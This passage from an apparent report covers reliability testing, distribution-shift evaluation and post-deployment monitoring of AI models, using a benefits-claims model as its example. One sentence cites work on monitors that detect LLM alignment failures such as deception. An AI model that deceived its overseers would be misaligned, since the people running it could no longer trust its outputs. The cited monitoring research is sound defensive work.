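For rare failures, the exact calculation above is safer than an ordinary standard error. With no failures in 299 tests, the ordinary formula gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies certainty that the model never fails.

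### Aircraft software and driverless cars

Engineers ran into these limits long before learned models became common. Civil aircraft must have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini point out that even this rate allows about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure, and with 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years. Fixing bugs during testing doesn't help enough. In one set of data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, nearly 12 times as much testing made the average time between failures only 3.6 times as long.

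Littlewood and Strigini also calculated that, for an observer with no earlier evidence, a system that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 without one. For an even chance of 10⁹ hours without a failure, the observer would first have to see the system run for 10⁹ hours without one.

These results don't set the same limit for every system. Butler and Finelli made an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and a test takes a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to about 16 months. The claims-sorting model is closer to this case, since a computer could run it on 30,000 claims in an afternoon. But caseworkers would need 10,000 hours to establish the right answers. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, similarly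 observed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so more of the doubt now concerned the test equipment and how failures were judged.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding safety level but acknowledges that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is difficult.

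*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, applied the formula to automated cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars were no worse, a developer would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take 12.5 years for a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. To show that the cars had 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference, would take about 11 billion miles, or 500 years for the same fleet. Injuries are more common, so showing a 20% reduction in them would take 161 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show their cars were safe by test driving alone.

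Driverless taxis have since covered much of that distance. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Its figures imply about three crashes that caused serious injury or death, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Crashes causing any injury were 82% less frequent.

Kalra and Paddock's 161 million miles were for detecting a 20% improvement, and a much larger improvement can be detected in far fewer miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a comparison that found an 80% lower rate of injury crashes after 7.1 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that an insurance study on which Waymo collaborated found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims over 25.3 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often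 than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study of about 50 million miles found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers.

The evidence on deaths is still limited. Waymo's comparison counts them together with serious injuries. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of showing with 95% confidence that Waymo's death rate is no higher than that.

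The driving record also does not solve the problem of evidence before release, because Waymo collected these miles after it had begun service. The company says it uses a safety case (a structured argument with supporting evidence) to judge beforehand whether a version is safe enough, and uses the crash record as a check afterwards. The miles cover a series of software versions, and the human benchmark excludes freeways. The reduction in injury crashes also ranged from 65% in Los Angeles to 90% in San Francisco, partly because human drivers crash at different rates in the two cities, so the figure for a new city could be different again.

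### Conservative Bayesian inference

An agency usually has some evidence before it tests a model, such as the developer's test results or several years of experience with an earlier model. In Bayesian statistics, an assessor expresses this evidence as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and then updates it with the test results. But assessors can seldom justify a whole distribution. In conservative Bayesian inference, they specify only the few probabilities they can defend, and then use the least favourable prior that fits. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, use this approach to derive worst-case values for the probability that software will handle its next uses without failing.

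Suppose the agency wants 95% confidence that the serious error rate is at most 1 in 1,000. From earlier evidence, its assessor believes with probability *θ* that the rate is 1 in 10,000 or lower, and can't say anything more. The least favourable prior puts *θ* at exactly 1 in 10,000 and everything else just above 1 in 1,000, where an unacceptable model is hardest to tell from an acceptable one. After *n* clean tests, the probability that the model meets the limit is at least

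*θ* × 0.9999ⁿ / (*θ* × 0.9999ⁿ + (1 − *θ*) × 0.999ⁿ)

| Assessor's prior belief *θ* | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |
| 95% | 0 |

The earlier formula required 2,995 tests. The comparison is rough because the two methods define confidence differently, but a strong prior clearly eliminates most of the tests, while a weak one doesn't reduce the number needed.

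One objection is that the prior determines the result, as it plainly does in the last row. Littlewood and Strigini give a similar example. An observer who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, but will test for only a thousand hours, essentially has to believe in that chance before testing begins.

The assessor might justify 90% from the developer's track record. If all *k* of the developer's previous models met the target, and the assessor had no other information, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2) that the next one will too. Reaching 90% would therefore take eight successes in a row. Each of those models would have needed its own evidence for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, either about 30,000 clean tests or a long and carefully checked period of service. The new model would also have to be similar to the old ones.

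If the model makes one serious error during the test, the guaranteed confidence falls to zero, however many clean tests follow. The assessor's belief in "1 in 10,000 or lower" is compatible with a model that never fails, so the least favourable prior puts all of *θ* on a failure rate of zero, which the error has ruled out. To recover, the assessor would have to defend a more detailed belief, such as the probability that the rate lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000.

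Salako and Muhammad cite work in which small departures from independence between tests significantly affected the conclusions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when the earlier evidence is weak, additional successes can make a conservative assessor *less* confident. Roughly, a long run of successes may then be better explained by a mediocre system whose successes come in streaks than by a good system.

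The method is still useful when the earlier evidence is good and other people can examine it. The agency should publish the prior along with the test results, because a reader who puts *θ* at 50% instead of 90% would get only 68% confidence from the same 830 clean tests.

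## Measuring performance under changed conditions

299 clean tests support a claim only about cases like those tested. If the agency wants to know how its claims-sorting model will handle cases from a new regional office or a surge of delivery-app workers, it needs test data that differ from the training data in the same way as those cases will. Without such data, it can sometimes use mathematics to extend an old result to the new conditions.

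### Building a shift test

The usual random split of data doesn't show how a model performs when conditions change. If the agency shuffles its past claims and sets aside a tenth for testing, every office, month and type of claimant appears in both training and testing. A shift test sets aside whole units instead, such as an office or a year. The agency could train on some regional offices and test on another, or train on earlier years and test on the latest one. The validation data should come from a different office that is also kept out of training.

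*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) presents ten data sets built on this principle. The table gives five of its results for models trained in the ordinary way.

| Task | What changes in the shift test | Familiar conditions | Shifted conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding tumours in tissue slides | A new hospital | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Classifying land use from satellite images | Later years, scored on the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
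| Judging product reviews | New users, scored at the 10th percentile of users | 71.9% | 53.8% |
| Completing program code | New code repositories | 75.4% | 67.9% |
| Detecting toxic comments | Scored on the worst demographic group instead of the average | 92.2% | 56.0% |

These drops are probably larger than a typical shift would cause, because Koh and colleagues selected data sets with large drops and left out several realistic shifts that made little difference, such as a change in the location of road scenes. They also tried three training methods designed to cope with shifts. These clearly beat ordinary training only on toxic comments, where they raised accuracy for the worst-performing group from 56% to as much as 70%. A model therefore still needs testing even if its supplier says it was trained to be robust.

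A model may make more errors at a new office because the office is unfamiliar or because its claims are harder. Suppose the model wrongly pays 4% of the claims that need review at familiar offices and 9% at the new one. To separate the two causes, Koh and colleagues recommend training a second model on a mixture that includes data from the new office, then testing both models there. If the second model's rate is 7%, only two of the five extra percentage points come from unfamiliarity, and more data from that office might remove them. The agency still has to base its release decision on the 9%, because that is the rate its claimants would experience.

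Averages can hide a bad result for one group, as the toxic-comment figures show, so a shift test should also report the result for the worst group. But the worst of many small groups will look bad partly by chance. If 20 offices all have a true error rate of 4% and the agency tests 100 claims from each, there is a 62% chance that at least one office will have a measured error rate of 8% or more. Each group's figure needs its sample size and a confidence limit beside it.

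Testers can also damage the inputs. ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, adds noise, blur, bad weather and digital faults to ordinary photographs at graded strengths. It became the standard robustness test for image models, but Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, argue that it no longer shows how modern models handle unfamiliar images, because they train on huge collections of web images that already contain plenty of blur and noise. LAION-C instead uses six more unusual distortions, such as rebuilding a picture from tiny unrelated pictures. Scores vary much more between models on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C, and the best models matched or beat the best of 19 human observers.

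*CNS-Bench* (2025) uses an image generator to produce realistic changes at graded strengths. It shows that model rankings change with the corruption applied, so a single robustness score depends heavily on what the testers chose to include. *Position Aware Layer Queries for Test Time Training in Vision Language Models* (2026) still describes ImageNet-C as widely used.

If the agency's offices scan paper forms badly, it should test the model on badly scanned forms. Whether the model was trained on such scans matters only if the agency wants to treat the result as evidence about other kinds of damage.

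Artificial shifts are often easier for models to handle than real ones. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025), prior training on a large image collection raised a small network's score from 62% to 82% on controlled data sets, but only from 54% to 62% on real-world ones. Real data can also contain shifts that nobody has noticed.

### Reweighting an old test

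Sometimes the agency knows how the mix of claims has changed but has no recent claims with checked answers. Importance weighting lets it reuse the old test. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of claim *x* in the test data and *q*(*x*) its probability in service. Each test claim receives the weight *w*(*x*) = *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*), and then

*R*(*Q*) = the average of *w*(*x*) × *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) over pairs (*x*, *y*) drawn from *P*

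This works because multiplying by *q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*) cancels the old frequency of each claim and puts the new one in its place. In the earlier example, delivery-app claims grew from 1% of the total to 20%, so each gets a weight of 20. All other claims fell from 99% to 80% and get a weight of about 0.81. With error rates of 30% and 2%, the estimate is

0.01 × 20 × 30% + 0.99 × 0.81 × 2% = 7.6%

which is the true error rate in service. The agency doesn't have to estimate a probability for every possible claim. As *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains, weights can come from slices of the data that matter to the model's errors, such as types of employment.

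The method works only if the right answer for each input stays the same, so it fails under concept shift. If the legislature lowers the income limit and the same people keep applying, then *q* equals *p*, every weight is 1, and the estimate stays at 2.28% however many mistakes the model now makes.

It also fails where test data are missing. If the old files contained no delivery-app claims, *p*(*x*) would be zero for them and there would be nothing to weight. If the files contained very few, the estimate would be unreliable. A test set of 1,000 claims would contain about ten from delivery-app workers, with three mistakes among them. Each mistake counts 20 times, so one more would raise the estimate from 7.6% to 9.6%. By a standard approximation, the weighted test is only as informative as about 215 unweighted claims.

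A data fault can also look like a change in the population. If the online form starts dropping the income field, the new claims will seem to come from people who declared no income, and the agency will give more weight to the wrong test cases. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* addresses cases where a data fault and a population change occur together.

### A bound based on the size of the shift

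If the loss is always between 0 and 1, as an error rate is, then

|*R*(*Q*) − *R*(*P*)| ≤ *TV*(*P*, *Q*)

*TV* is the total variation distance, the largest difference between an event's probability under *P* and its probability under *Q*. When there are only a few types of case, it is half the sum of the absolute changes in their shares. The share of delivery-app claims rose by 19 percentage points and the share of other claims fell by 19, so if nothing else changed, the distance is ½ × (0.19 + 0.19) = 0.19. The error rate in service can therefore be at most 2.28% + 19% = 21.3%.

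The true figure is 7.6%, so the bound is valid but loose. It allows for the model getting every additional claim wrong and having got every claim they displaced right. The error rates of the two groups actually differ by 28 points, and 19% of 28 points is the 5.3-point rise that occurred. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) explains that such bounds allow accuracy to vary widely unless the distance is small. The distance is also hard to estimate when each claim has dozens of fields.

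*Certified Learning Under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) bounds the rise in error rate differently, by multiplying the distance the inputs have moved by the model's sensitivity, meaning how much its output can change when an input changes slightly. As stated, this bound can't be right in general. A model that marks every claim "pay" has zero sensitivity, so the bound implies that its error rate can never rise, but it does rise if the mix moves towards claims that should go to review. The bound also needs the assumption that the correct answers change gradually from one input to the next.

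As Gokavarapu and colleagues point out, benefit claims without checked answers can show that the inputs have changed, but not whether the right answer to each input has changed. To find that out, the agency would need checked answers from service or other information, such as a notice that the benefit rules have been amended.

### Accuracy on the line

Accuracy under shift is often much more predictable than it could be in the worst case. Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models of many kinds and compared each model's accuracy on familiar and shifted data. After a standard rescaling, the points usually fell close to a straight line. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation between 219 models tested on a fresh collection of ImageNet-style photographs, and 98.4% between 162 models tested on later satellite images.

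This pattern, "accuracy on the line", means that the model with the best ordinary test score is usually also the best under those shifts. However, accuracy under shift was often substantially lower than on the ordinary test, and evaluators need checked answers from the new conditions to fit the line relating the two scores.

Miller and colleagues themselves reported exceptions. Models that were 95% accurate on tissue slides from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% accurate (no better than guessing) to 95% accurate on slides from a new hospital. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) reports real data on which models with better ordinary scores tended to score worse under shift. On such data, a developer who always keeps the version with the best ordinary score will discard the versions that perform best under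 shift.

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) finds that the usual pattern can reverse when some training answers are wrong, the data contain a misleading cue, and models fit the wrong answers exactly. In an experiment with coloured digits, the pattern held when the training answers were correct, or when training stopped before the models had fitted the errors. This matters for the benefits agency because its training answers are caseworkers' past decisions, some of which were wrong.

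The original finding may also reflect the benchmarks as much as the models. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most of the popular shift tests don't include the kind of change that makes a shortcut harmful. If surgical ink predicts cancer in both the training clinics and the test clinic, a model that relies on ink will do well in both.

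*Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines subsets of shifted test sets where results differ from the average. For chest X-rays from a new source, the correlation across models between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on the new X-rays was 0.86, but on a subset of 55,000 of the 71,433 X-rays it was −0.60. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions, including an enlarged area around the heart.

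A search for reversed correlations could find some by chance, so the researchers chose the subsets using one group of models and checked them on others. Random subsets kept the usual positive correlation. The size of the reversed subset varied a lot, and in a test on sketches of objects it was only 250 of 3,929 images. These results are a reason for the agency to check how candidate models rank within each group of claimants before choosing the one with the best average.

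### Estimating accuracy without checked answers

Checked answers are expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate accuracy from unlabelled data. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) uses the fact that two models can agree or disagree on a claim even if nobody knows the right answer:

1. Run several models on familiar claims and on new ones, and record how often each pair agrees on each set.
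2. Fit a line that relates agreement on the new claims to agreement on the familiar ones.
3. Take a model's known accuracy on familiar claims and use the same line to predict its accuracy on the new ones.

This works because, among neural networks that show accuracy on the line, the agreement line has nearly the same slope and intercept as the accuracy line. Testers can check whether the agreement rates form a line, and should not use the method if they don't. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) extends the idea to large pretrained models.

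Other estimators rely on a model's confidence, or on changes in how often it gives each answer. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) points out that confidence that matches accuracy on familiar data often stops matching it when the data shifts. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) similarly criticises most methods for taking all their evidence from the model under evaluation, whose predictions may be biased in the new conditions. Its method adds a separate foundation model as a second source of evidence.

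The estimates can be accurate enough to raise a warning but not to support an acceptance decision. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026), most estimates from the better method were within 10 percentage points of the detector's true error rate. An estimate of 13% for a model with a true error rate of 4% would be within that margin, so the agency couldn't use such estimates to enforce a 5% limit.

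These methods also fail under concept shift. If the income limit changes but the claims don't, the predictions of models trained on the old rules will agree as often as before, and with the same confidence, so the estimated accuracy won't change.

### Letting the model abstain

In selective prediction, a model answers only when a score, such as its confidence, is above a threshold, and passes all other cases to a person. For example, the agency might pay a claim automatically only if the model's confidence is above 0.95. The two figures to report are precision, the share of the model's answers that are right, and coverage, the share of cases it answers. Raising the threshold usually improves precision and lowers coverage.

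To certify a threshold, the agency sets aside calibration data, which are cases with checked answers that were not used in training. It counts the errors above the threshold and calculates an upper confidence limit, as in ordinary acceptance testing.

Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Available Guardrails*, studied how much data such certificates need. Suppose the target is 90% precision with 95% confidence, and the model's true error rate on the cases it answers is 5%. To have an 80% chance of obtaining the certificate, a developer needs 179 answered calibration cases. To certify 50 groups at once, the developer needs 450 cases per group. If the true error rate is 9%, which still meets the target, the developer needs 13,407 per group.

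Merging small groups until they pass is therefore tempting. This can be reasonable for similar products, but it would defeat the purpose if it combined delivery-app workers with salaried staff. Priye and colleagues recommend fixing any group with legal or fairness significance in advance. However, in one data set, forbidding merges across meaningful categories reduced coverage by 17 to 25 percentage points.

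They also tested what happens to a certificate when conditions change. They trained five models to sort requests to a virtual assistant, set a target of 90% precision, and ran 30 repetitions with each model. They tested two kinds of shift. One raised the share of requests that fit none of the assistant's categories from about 6% in the original data. The other turned some of the models' confident right answers into wrong ones without changing the requests, as a change in the rules would.

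| Shift | Repair | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of requests fit no category | None | 75.3% | not given |
| 30% of requests fit no category | Reweighting with the true shares | 93.5% | 45.5% |
| 30% of requests fit no category | Reweighting with estimated shares | 86.7% | 68.7% |
| Changed answers, 5% severity | New calibration with fresh labels | 91.3% | 51.7% |
| Changed answers, 10% severity | New calibration with fresh labels | No certificate | 0% |

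Reweighting corrected for the change in the mix, but only with the true shares, which an operator seldom knows. It did not help when the answers changed, because the requests looked the same. Fresh labels worked up to a point, beyond which the procedure correctly certified nothing. Certifying nothing is safe, but an agency would then need enough caseworkers to handle every claim.

Detection was also slow. With labels for 5% of the traffic, a monitor caught a 2.5% change in the answers within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. Alarms in service can be useful, but the model may give many wrong answers before one sounds.

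### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces a set of possible answers instead of one. For the claims-sorting model the set could be "pay", "review" or both, and a caseworker would take the claims that get both. The agency might construct the sets like this:

1. It runs the model on 999 calibration claims and scores each one by how little probability the model gave to the correct answer.
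2. It sorts the scores from smallest to largest and takes the 950th as a threshold.
3. For a new claim, it includes every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

If the new claim comes from the same distribution, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the order. That score therefore has at least a 95% chance of being no higher than the threshold, in which case the set contains the correct answer. The guarantee holds however bad the model is, since a bad model produces more sets with both answers. This 95% is also called coverage, although in selective prediction coverage means the share of cases the model answers.

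The 95% is an average over all claims. Suppose the sets contain the right answer for 96% of familiar claims but only 60% of delivery-app claims. Coverage is 95.6% when delivery-app claims make up 1% of the total, but falls to 88.8% when they make up 20%. The guarantee then no longer holds, because the claims in service differ from the calibration claims.

Some versions of conformal prediction are designed for changing conditions. Weighted conformal prediction applies importance weights, so it requires information about how the inputs have changed. Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the threshold as real outcomes arrive and keeps coverage at the target level on average over a long run. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) shows how badly a certificate from this family of methods can fail on an electricity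 grid.

### A 15% budget on the power grid

Grid operators have to know whether losing any single line would overload another. Calculating this exactly for every possible outage is slow, so they score outages with a quick approximation and skip the exact calculation for those that look safe. Manoharan calibrated a threshold for skipping on past data so that at most 15% of the skipped outages would cause an overload. He then changed the load on three public test networks.

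The certificate held on one network. On the other two, between 50% and 86% of the skipped outages would have caused an overload. Under heavy load, the approximation gave low danger scores to dangerous outages, so a threshold learned under lighter load missed them.

An adaptive threshold helped but still failed. On the largest network, 97% of a set of dangerous outages received scores that predicted no overload. No threshold can separate dangerous outages from safe ones with the same score, so the violation rate could not fall much below 50%.

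Manoharan's repair is to take a new random sample for every operating decision:

1. Score every possible outage with the quick approximation.
2. Choose some outages at random, without regard to their scores, and run the exact calculation on them.
3. Start with the strictest threshold and relax it step by step, for as long as the sample shows with 90% confidence that at most 15% of the outages below it are dangerous.
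4. Run the exact calculation on everything above the final threshold and skip the rest.

The guarantee holds even if the approximation is inaccurate or conditions have changed, because the sample comes from current conditions. If the approximation is useless, no threshold passes and the operator checks everything. In the tests, the method avoided 29% to 75% of the exact calculations, and about 1% or fewer of the outages it left unchecked were dangerous.

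The savings shrink when conditions are worst. In another experiment, a cost-cutting controller ran one network in a way that raised the share of dangerous outages from 30% to 61%. The old certificate then had a violation rate of 16.6%. The audited version kept the rate to 4.3% but had to run 84% of the exact calculations. The guarantee also limits only the overall violation rate, so an outage that the operator skips could still be disastrous. Manoharan suggests always checking a short list of the most serious outages.

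The benefits agency could copy this design. Each month it would hold the claims marked "pay", have caseworkers check a random sample, and release the rest only if the sample showed that wrong payments were within the limit. For a limit of 1% at 95% confidence, caseworkers would have to check 299 claims and find no errors, which would take about 100 hours. Checking is easier for the grid operator, because an exact calculation takes about 12 milliseconds and is reliable. Caseworkers are slower and miss some errors, and claimants would have to wait for their money.

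### What a shift report can claim

Shift tests can only cover changes that somebody thought of. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) proves that no amount of testing on the original data removes this problem. Suppose the claim form has a field for a delivery platform's reference number, and it is blank in every old file. One model ignores the field, and another would mark any claim with a number in it "pay". The two models match on every old claim, even in their confidence and conformal coverage, but diverge once claimants start filling in the field. This is an extreme case of underspecification.

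Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that finding such a flaw before release requires access to the model's internal workings, which a customer using a supplier's model over the internet usually doesn't have. The proof shows that such pairs of models can exist, but not how common they are. An invariance test on that field would be an easier way to find this flaw, but the tester would first have to suspect that the field mattered.

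A shift report should therefore list each change, how large it was in the test, and the result for each group. The agency's report could state that the model's error rate is expected to stay below 5% while delivery-app claims make up less than 11% of the total and the current income rules apply. It could also give the error rate measured for a regional office whose data the developers had kept out of training. An official can turn those statements into conditions of use. The report should also list foreseeable changes that nobody tested, such as a new income limit, so that the official doesn't assume the model passed on them. The report supports no claim about changes on neither list, however well the model did on the others.

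## Monitoring a model in service

A shift report might allow the claims-sorting model to run while delivery-app workers make up less than 11% of claims and the income rules stay the same. Somebody then has to keep checking that both conditions hold and that the model is as accurate as expected. The agency's security team already monitors the system, but for break-ins, new vulnerabilities and unauthorised configuration changes.

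A security analyst can often investigate an alert using the system's own records, such as logs of a 3 a.m. login from an unusual country. Those logs don't show whether a model's "pay" decision was wrong, so someone has to find the right answer elsewhere, perhaps in tax records that arrive a month later.

### What NIST found

The NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026, AI 800-4) divides monitoring into six categories. The examples here are for the benefits agency.

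| Category | What it checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | The share of checked decisions that were wrong |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent across its infrastructure | Failed requests and slow answers |
| Human factors | Whether the system is clear and useful to people | How often caseworkers overrule the model |
| Security | Whether the system is open to attack or misuse | Many claims that repeat one odd phrase |
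| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and rules | Whether claimants get the notices the law requires |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether the system has wide effects on people | Whether eligible people stop applying |

Rao and colleagues first drafted the categories from 23 papers, with some help from three language models. They then held three online workshops in April and May 2025 with people from government, industry, universities and civil society, and followed citations until they had 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the collected statements by category and by type of difficulty. The report gives total attendance as over 250, although the figures for the three workshops add up to 216. The report is a good record of what practitioners find hard, but it doesn't measure how common each problem is or test which methods work.

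Participants asked how to tell when drift has made a model out of date, and many had no agreed baseline or threshold to judge it against. They also lacked ground truth, meaning answers known to be correct that they could compare with the model's. In service, these answers are often late, expensive or unavailable.

Fragmented logs make both problems worse. The benefits agency might keep claims on the web server, the model's answers in a separate log, corrections in the caseworkers' system, and recovered amounts in the finance office's records. Unless all four use the same claim number, nobody can calculate an error rate. Each entry should also include the model version, so the agency can tell which decisions a faulty version made.

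### Tests on inputs and outputs

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) recommends separate statistical tests for a change in the data and for a fall in performance. The agency has four main methods, and only the last measures performance directly.

| Method | Needs right answers? | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
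| Input test | No | New kinds of claimant, a broken form field | A change in the rules |
| Output test | No | A jump in how often the model answers "pay" | Errors that balance out |
| Out-of-distribution detector | No | Single claims unlike the training data | Errors on claims that look familiar |
| Audit of a labelled sample | Yes | A rise in errors from any cause | A rise that is small, recent or confined to a small group |

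An input test compares new claims with a reference sample:

1. The agency chooses fields that matter, such as employment, income and region.
2. It records what share of the reference claims has each value.
3. Every week, it works out the same shares for the new claims.
4. It raises an alarm if the difference passes a limit.

Financial firms often measure the difference with the population stability index (PSI). If a value's share is *p* in the reference sample and *q* in the new claims, then

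PSI = the sum of (*q* − *p*) × ln(*q*/*p*) over all the values

When delivery-app claims grow from 1% to 20% of the total, the PSI is 0.61. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) reports that firms typically treat anything above 0.2 as a significant shift, but that this limit has no theoretical basis or known error rate. In this example the limit would work well only by coincidence. The PSI reaches 0.2 when delivery-app claims make up about 9.5% of the total, shortly before the 11% at which the model's overall error rate passes 5%. On another field, the same limit could be reached much too early or too late.

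The main advantage of input tests is speed. An office that handles 100 claims a day would go from about one delivery-app claim a day to 20, which anyone would notice on the first day. A slow change is easier to miss, particularly if the agency compares each month only with the month before. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) describes a similar problem in monitors that keep adding new data to the reference sample, since the changed cases gradually come to count as normal. The reference sample should therefore stay fixed.

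Like reweighting, input tests fail under concept shift if the inputs look the same. After a cut in the income limit, the PSI would stay at zero. Solozobov added artificial shifts to a data set of about 590,000 transactions and withheld the correct answers for 30 to 180 days. A combination of monitors that didn't use the answers detected every shift that involved the inputs, but missed those that changed only the answers.

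Input tests also flag harmless changes, such as more claims from a region the model handles well. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes a monitor that uses disagreement between models to ignore such changes, although its guarantees hold only under certain assumptions.

An output test makes the same comparison for the model's answers, for example the share of claims marked "pay". It would quickly detect a model that had started marking every claim "pay". But if the model wrongly marks three more claims in every hundred "pay" and wrongly sends three more to review, the shares stay the same. A change in the shares can also be correct, since the model should send more claims to review during a wave of fraud.

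### Empty prediction sets

Monitoring can also watch for empty prediction sets from conformal prediction, described earlier. A set is empty when no answer passes the threshold. If the claims-sorting model needs 70% confidence to include an answer, a claim that it scores as 60% "pay" and 40% "review" gets an empty set.

*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (Li, 2026) tested this on security agents that sort network traffic into five categories, such as normal traffic and denial-of-service attacks. Li trained and calibrated six open language models on traffic from one data set, then ran them on 2,000 samples from another. Repeating this with the data sets swapped gave 12 tests. About 4% of the sets were empty when the traffic came from the same data set used for training. When it came from the other data set, 96% to 100% were empty in every test, and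 none contained the right answer.

The operator would see this very clear signal immediately, without needing to know the right answers. It occurs because the models had given their answers probabilities close to 1 on familiar traffic, so calibration set a very high threshold. One model needed a probability of 0.988 to include an answer, but after the shift it gave no right answer a probability above 0.866.

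However, the number of empty sets doesn't measure how much accuracy has fallen. When one model was moved to a different network, all its sets were empty, but its top answer was still right 78% of the time. With the move in the opposite direction, the same model was right only 0.6% of the time and had slightly fewer empty sets. Moving to a different network is also a severe shift, and a gradual change in benefit claims might produce only a few more empty sets each month.

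### Out-of-distribution detectors

An out-of-distribution detector examines one input at a time. It usually scores the input by the model's confidence, or by how far the model's internal representation of the input is from those of the training examples, and flags the input if the score passes a threshold.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that neither score measures what the operator wants to know. The claims-sorting model may have low confidence on a familiar claim because the claimant's income is close to the limit, or high confidence on an unfamiliar claim because it resembles something else. They found that larger models and more data did not remove the mismatch.

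Still, a detector can be useful alongside other checks. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) combined detectors with guard models, which judge whether a conversation is safe. On failures such as deception, a small guard model with a detector outperformed a guard model 20 times its size. This is fairly strong evidence that unfamiliarity is worth measuring, even imperfectly.

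A flag is more reliable when unfamiliar claims are more common. Suppose claims from delivery-app workers are unfamiliar, and a detector flags 80% of them and 5% of all other claims. If delivery-app workers make 1% of all claims, only 14% of the flagged claims are theirs. That share rises to 80% if they make 20% of all claims.

### The cost of delay

In a labelled audit, the agency draws claims at random, has caseworkers establish the right answers, and compares them with the model's answers. The sample shouldn't come only from complaints, because people who receive money by mistake rarely complain. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) uses a statistical test for a harmful rise over the original error rate, to avoid raising an alarm when the model has improved.

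Suppose the error rate rises suddenly from 2.28% to 7.6%, as in the delivery-app example. The agency accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise. With *p*₀ as the old rate and *p*₁ as the new one, the usual normal approximation gives

*n* = ((1.645 × √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀))² ≈ 78

or about 80 checked claims. (An exact calculation gives 87, with an alarm at five errors.)

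If an office makes 100 decisions a day and reviews 1% of them, it takes 80 days to collect a sample of 80. If the correct answer for each decision takes another 30 days to arrive, the alarm comes after about 110 days. By then the model has made 11,000 decisions and got about 836 wrong. About 250 of those errors would have happened at the old error rate, so the shift has caused nearly 600.

More review shortens this, at 20 minutes of caseworkers' time per claim:

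| Share reviewed | Days until the alarm | Wrong decisions by then | Caseworkers' time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 110 | 836 | 20 minutes |
| 5% | 46 | 350 | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 10% | 38 | 289 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 100% | 31 | 236 | 33 hours |

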